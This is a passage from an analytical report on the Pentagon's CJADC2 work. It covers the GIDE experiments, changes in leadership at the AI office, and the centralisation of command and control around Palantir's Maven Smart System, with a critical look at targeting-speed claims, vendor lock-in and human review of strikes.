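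Plumb tried to widen the industry pool at the first GIDE industry day, on July 16, 2024. According to Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to expand industry pool for CJADC2 experimentation*, she told reporters that the combatant commands and services would first identify a gap. Her office would then publish the requirement through Tradewinds, its purchasing hub, and choose the most promising proposals for a GIDE round. Evaluators would judge whether each tool worked and whether it was the right fit for the gap. Tools that passed could go through normal acquisition for wider use, while others could return for more testing.

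This would give a small company a way into the Pentagon even if it did not already know the organizers. A sale would still depend on someone, usually one of the services, paying for the tool year after year.

The industry day was part of a larger plan that Plumb had announced in May, called Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories). Under it, the department would separately buy the data infrastructure, licenses for mature applications with many users, and experimental tools of the kind tested in GIDE. Companies and government offices could connect their own platforms and applications to the shared system, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). In principle, the department could then replace one company's application without rebuilding everything around it.

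Strohmeyer had described a similar goal for GIDE's users, a changing collection of applications for people at different levels, from a four-star commander to a junior leader in the field, all drawing on the same data, Breaking Defense reported. This differs from the single shared picture of the battlefield that officials often talk about. A theater commander and a platoon leader do need different screens, but two applications could analyze the same data differently and lead their users to different conclusions about the same target.

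Open DAGIR did not quickly end concerns about vendor lock, which still appeared in GAO's audit almost a year after Plumb's announcement. The department has since chosen a single company's platform, Maven, as its main command-and-control software.

### GIDE X and the series since 2025

A full GIDE round brought together many commands, and if two systems failed to exchange data, participants could spend the event fixing the connection instead of trying out the tools. Lindsey Sheppard, who directed the AI office's Advanced Command and Control Accelerator, said at a Hudson Institute event on March 31, 2025, that her team would address this by running smaller experiments, called GIDE X, between the large ones. Each would focus on a particular technical or integration problem.

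Once those problems were resolved, Sheppard said, a full round could focus on "leave-behind capability", tools that stay with users after the experiment ends. Operators would test updates on the live networks they used every day, according to MeriTalk. This was a reasonable response to a common weakness of military experiments, in which engineers make a system work for a week and then remove it. It also suggests that, a year after Hicks's announcement, connecting systems still took enough work to need its own series of experiments.

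After GIDE 13, in spring 2025, the AI office left Indo-Pacific Command with several data mesh nodes, local equipment meant to keep data moving between forces in the field. Participants also connected outside companies' software to the department's data infrastructure (DefenseScoop, 2025). The schedule had apparently slipped by then. The department had completed 11 rounds by July 2024 and planned the next for September, so at one round every 90 days, GIDE 13 should have taken place around December.

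According to MeriTalk, the AI office's chief information officer had set a more ambitious goal of demonstrating "the ultimate example" of CJADC2 by the end of 2025, culminating in a worldwide joint activity. It is unclear whether the office met this goal.

It is also unclear whether GIDE still runs in December 2026. In July the office's website still described the experiments as "held quarterly", but GIDE 13 appears to be the latest numbered round to have received public coverage. Cameron Stanley, who now runs the office, did not mention GIDE when he described its work to a House subcommittee in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) instead described working with combatant commands through "Pacesetting Projects", which are short, narrowly focused AI efforts, and said the department would consider centralizing CJADC2 as Maven became a program of record. Vincent reported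 that the renamed office removed basic information about its current priorities from its website in November.

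## The move to Maven Smart System under Feinberg and Stanley

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, who ran the investment firm Cerberus before joining the government, put an existing product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, at the center of CJADC2. He assigned the AI office to manage it. The office was poorly prepared to take on more work because many of its senior and technical staff had left during 2025, and four people had led it in the year after Radha Plumb's departure.

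### The AI office after Plumb

Plumb left in January 2025, and her principal deputy, Margie Palmieri, ran the office for about three months. DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* (2025) gave April 21 as the start date for her permanent successor, Douglas Matty, who had founded the Army's AI Integration Center. Matty left in December, after eight months, to work on Golden Dome, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, became acting head, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Cameron Stanley's appointment on January 12, 2026, MeriTalk reported. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had led Project Maven, the program that produced the Maven Smart System, from late 2021 to early 2024.

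The office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary under Matty. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* describes the August 14, 2025, memo that gave Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, "authority, direction, and control" of the office. A defense official said the change would not add layers of review. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the change "an effective demotion". It quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as saying that such a move signals to the force "This isn't a priority."

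Shanahan's worry had a precedent. Senior officials had reportedly said that answering to research and engineering reduced the influence of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Congress ordered the unit's director to report straight to the secretary. But the AI office's lower rank does not seem to have hurt Maven. Feinberg took a close interest in it, and the department asked for far more money for it.

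Losing staff may have been the bigger problem. Michael told DefenseScoop that good people had left because the office "wasn't moving to capability", and that they were hard to replace when private companies paid AI specialists so well.

The office changed its name in November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanley said the new name showed that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programs continued, and Vincent noted that the order neither changed AI regulations nor marked a technical milestone.

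### How Maven grew into a command-and-control platform

Project Maven began in 2017 by building computer-vision models to flag objects of interest in drone video, which analysts were spending up to 16 hours a day watching. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. In 2022 the department split the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, produced the vision models, while the AI office paid for Maven Smart System licenses and managed the system's text-based functions.

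CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the platform uses those models. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. When a model finds a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it. The user selects the target, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it, accounting for time, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without switching systems.

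The best public evidence of how much staff Maven saves comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that relied on more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but that alone does not explain so large a difference.

The contracts grew quickly. In May 2024 the department signed a five-year agreement with Palantir worth up to $480 million, initially to serve five combatant commands. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The fiscal 2027 budget request exceeds that five-year ceiling in a single year, with more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, out of more than $2 billion for command-and-control applications. The same budget line was $103 million in fiscal 2025, and the department plans to request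 more than $1.9 billion for it every year from 2028 to 2031, according to budget documents reviewed by DefenseScoop.

The number of users also grew. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted Michael's deputy, James Mazol, as saying that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. But Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that it had "over 50 thousand". Either his figure was several months old or most of the growth after January came over the summer. Neither official said how many people use the system regularly.

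The Marine Corps told its units that from October 1 they must provide Maven accounts to authorized personnel at every level, on whichever networks they may use (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Stanley has spoken of reaching more than three million users across the department.

### Feinberg's memo of March 9

In a four-page memo, Feinberg told the department to make "AI-enabled decision-making" the "cornerstone of our strategy" for CJADC2. The 2024 minimum viable capability had mostly connected existing systems, whereas Feinberg started with a tool that every combatant command already used and proposed to organize the rest around it.

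The memo contained almost two dozen instructions, mostly about who would manage Maven. Within 30 days, NGA was to hand over the system's administration and oversight to a program office inside the AI office. Michael's directorate would replace NGA as authorizing official, the role that decides whether a system is secure enough to run on military networks. The Army would manage all the contracts under an existing agreement. Maven would become a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* adds that Michael's directorate could adjust the timelines if a step threatened to disrupt the service to troops.

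Feinberg argued that program-of-record status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the services do not properly take on training and maintenance until a program has that status. But she thought Maven had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and worried that the new status might squash innovation.

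Stanley seems to share some of that worry. In May, he told a House subcommittee that programs of record are built for scale but not for speed, and that older ones had often delivered tools that were already obsolete. He now has to run one, or something close to it, while avoiding those problems. The 2027 money will help with scale. Users have come to expect software changes within days, and whether Maven's engineers can still make them that quickly depends on how much of the usual review process comes with the money.

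The memo was more tentative about CJADC2 as a whole. Feinberg told Michael to write a "CJADC2 Acceleration Plan" and to assess whether the department needed a direct reporting program manager, a single official who would oversee all CJADC2 work and answer to the department's top leaders. The plan would also consider moving Maven permanently into a CJADC2 program office. A separate internal proposal went further and would have created an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, combining Maven with the AI office's data mesh equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite*. The Pentagon said it had nothing to announce.

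As of August, the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to an official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. The table shows the situation in early December 2026, as far as it is publicly known.

| Step in the memo | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Move Maven's management from NGA to the AI office | Apparently done, at least in large part. The office had a Maven program director by August, and Vincent described the system as anchored there in November. |
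| Make Maven a program of record by the end of September | Unconfirmed. In late November Vincent still referred to a directive to make it one. |
| Put all Maven contracts under the Army's agreement | Unconfirmed. |
| Write the CJADC2 Acceleration Plan | Unclear. No version appears to be public. |
| Assess a single CJADC2 manager | Outcome unknown. The department does not appear to have announced a manager. |

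The department has probably decided who manages Maven, but not who manages CJADC2. The second decision is harder because it affects the services' control of their own budgets.

### Stanley's claims about the Iran campaign

The memo came out during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In his testimony, Stanley said that Maven and the office's data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and "compress targeting timelines from days into seconds". He later said that effort lasted 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day.

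CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times what had been possible before. It is hard to say how much of that rate Maven explains, because the number of strikes also depends on the available aircraft and munitions and on the enemy's defenses. Planners also usually choose many of a campaign's opening targets in advance, so the first day's total is little evidence of how fast anyone could find and approve a new one.

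Stanley also said that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". This is a different measure from "days into seconds". Synchronizing targeting normally means fitting many strikes into one plan, so that aircraft, weapons and intelligence are available when needed and units do not get in each other's way. The figure in seconds presumably covers a much smaller task, such as matching one detected target with a weapon. Stanley did not define either task, and for either figure his testimony gives no start and end points, no sample of cases and no indication of whether he meant a typical time or the best one.

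Neither figure measures accuracy, since a staff can process a wrong target as quickly as a right one. To judge accuracy, Congress would need to know how often the software mislabeled objects, how often people caught the mistakes, and how many strikes hit something other than the intended target. Stanley gave none of this data in his written testimony. He said the campaign had settled "whether it works", leaving only how to expand it to more users, but that conclusion is premature if "works" includes hitting the right targets.

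He said the Maven team had built "tools that amplify human judgment". Engineers sat with the people who would use the software, studied how they made decisions under pressure and designed it around them. There is a good case for this claim. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analyzing it. Software that collects the data could leave far more time for judgment.

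But that depends on what commanders do with the time saved. If Cukor's figures held for the 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war, its members together did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. The 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps cell could not match that even if Maven did all their data collection. A tool can therefore give each analyst more time to think while reducing the analysis each target receives, though the comparison is rough because many of the 2,000 were surely not analysts.

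The software's labels also need checking. CSIS says analysts remain responsible for this, and Maven makes it quick and easy. Stanley said of analysts who watched drone video all day, "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." Someone who approves hundreds of yellow boxes in a shift could have the same trouble.

### Dependence on Palantir

A former senior defense official warned DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven "the" command-and-control platform, on which everything else ran, it would "lock them in for a decade".

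The Marine Corps describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform whose data and interfaces belong to the department. If so, the department could in principle take both to another supplier. Plumb's Open DAGIR plan also gave other companies a way to connect their products to Maven's data environment, and the 2027 request includes money for outside vendors to build applications on it.

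The core software is commercial, and Stanley has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Outside applications make the department less dependent on Palantir for particular functions, but they could also make it more dependent on the platform, because each one would have to be rebuilt if the department left.

A dispute over one component has shown how hard replacement can be. Maven's language-model features, which let users question the data in ordinary English, ran on Anthropic's Claude model. Manson (2026) reported in March, in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*, that US forces were widely using Maven against Iran. Around the same time, Anthropic refused a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and removed the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled Anthropic a supply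 chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Michael said afterward that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. He promised that the department would never again depend on any one model in this way. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Avoiding such dependence is sensible, but the department depends on Palantir in the same way, and Maven would be much harder to replace than the model inside it.

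### From a shared picture to ordering strikes

The same former official distinguished a platform for sharing information and intelligence from one for command and control, calling them "two fundamentally different things". If the shared information contains an error, a commander acting through other channels has another chance to notice it. When the same platform also ranks the weapons and sends the order, the error can result in a mistaken strike.

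Officials can reply that a person still selects the target, chooses the weapon and gives the order, and nothing in the public demonstrations contradicts this. Another former official, or perhaps the same one, told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

The reply is fair but incomplete, because the department has already moved beyond a shared picture. Stanley's demonstration went from identifying a target to acting on it, "all from one system". He also told Congress that European Command had turned Maven into a "unified, AI-powered command and control capability". Moving detections by hand between separate systems was slow and surely caused mistakes, but it also meant that several people saw the data before anyone fired. If the department removes those steps, it should know how many errors they caught, and it has published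 no figure for this.

Relying on a single platform also makes an outage more serious. Maven runs in the cloud, and Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. The AI office has been installing local equipment with forward units, and the 2027 request includes $60 million for a virtual command center designed for people with poor connections.

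### Who runs Maven

Army Colonel Melissa "Molly" Solsbury became Maven's program director in the summer of 2026. She had been a senior intelligence officer with special operations forces and had commanded a military intelligence brigade. According to her official CDAO biography, *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, she was responsible for "partnering with the services" to expand and integrate the system. Unlike the J6 directors, she had a popular product to offer the services. Sources told DefenseScoop that she was also steering work on a broader command-and-control program.

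Solsbury had probably left the job by late November, though this rests on one anonymous source. The source told Vincent that she was no longer program director and that several other senior posts in the office were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm her role or identify anyone else in it.

Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail", because Congress, companies and troops need to know who is accountable. The Pentagon has generally answered questions about Maven by citing operational security. That is a good reason to withhold details of how commands use the system in a war, but a weaker one for withholding the director's name, since the office published her biography on its website in August.
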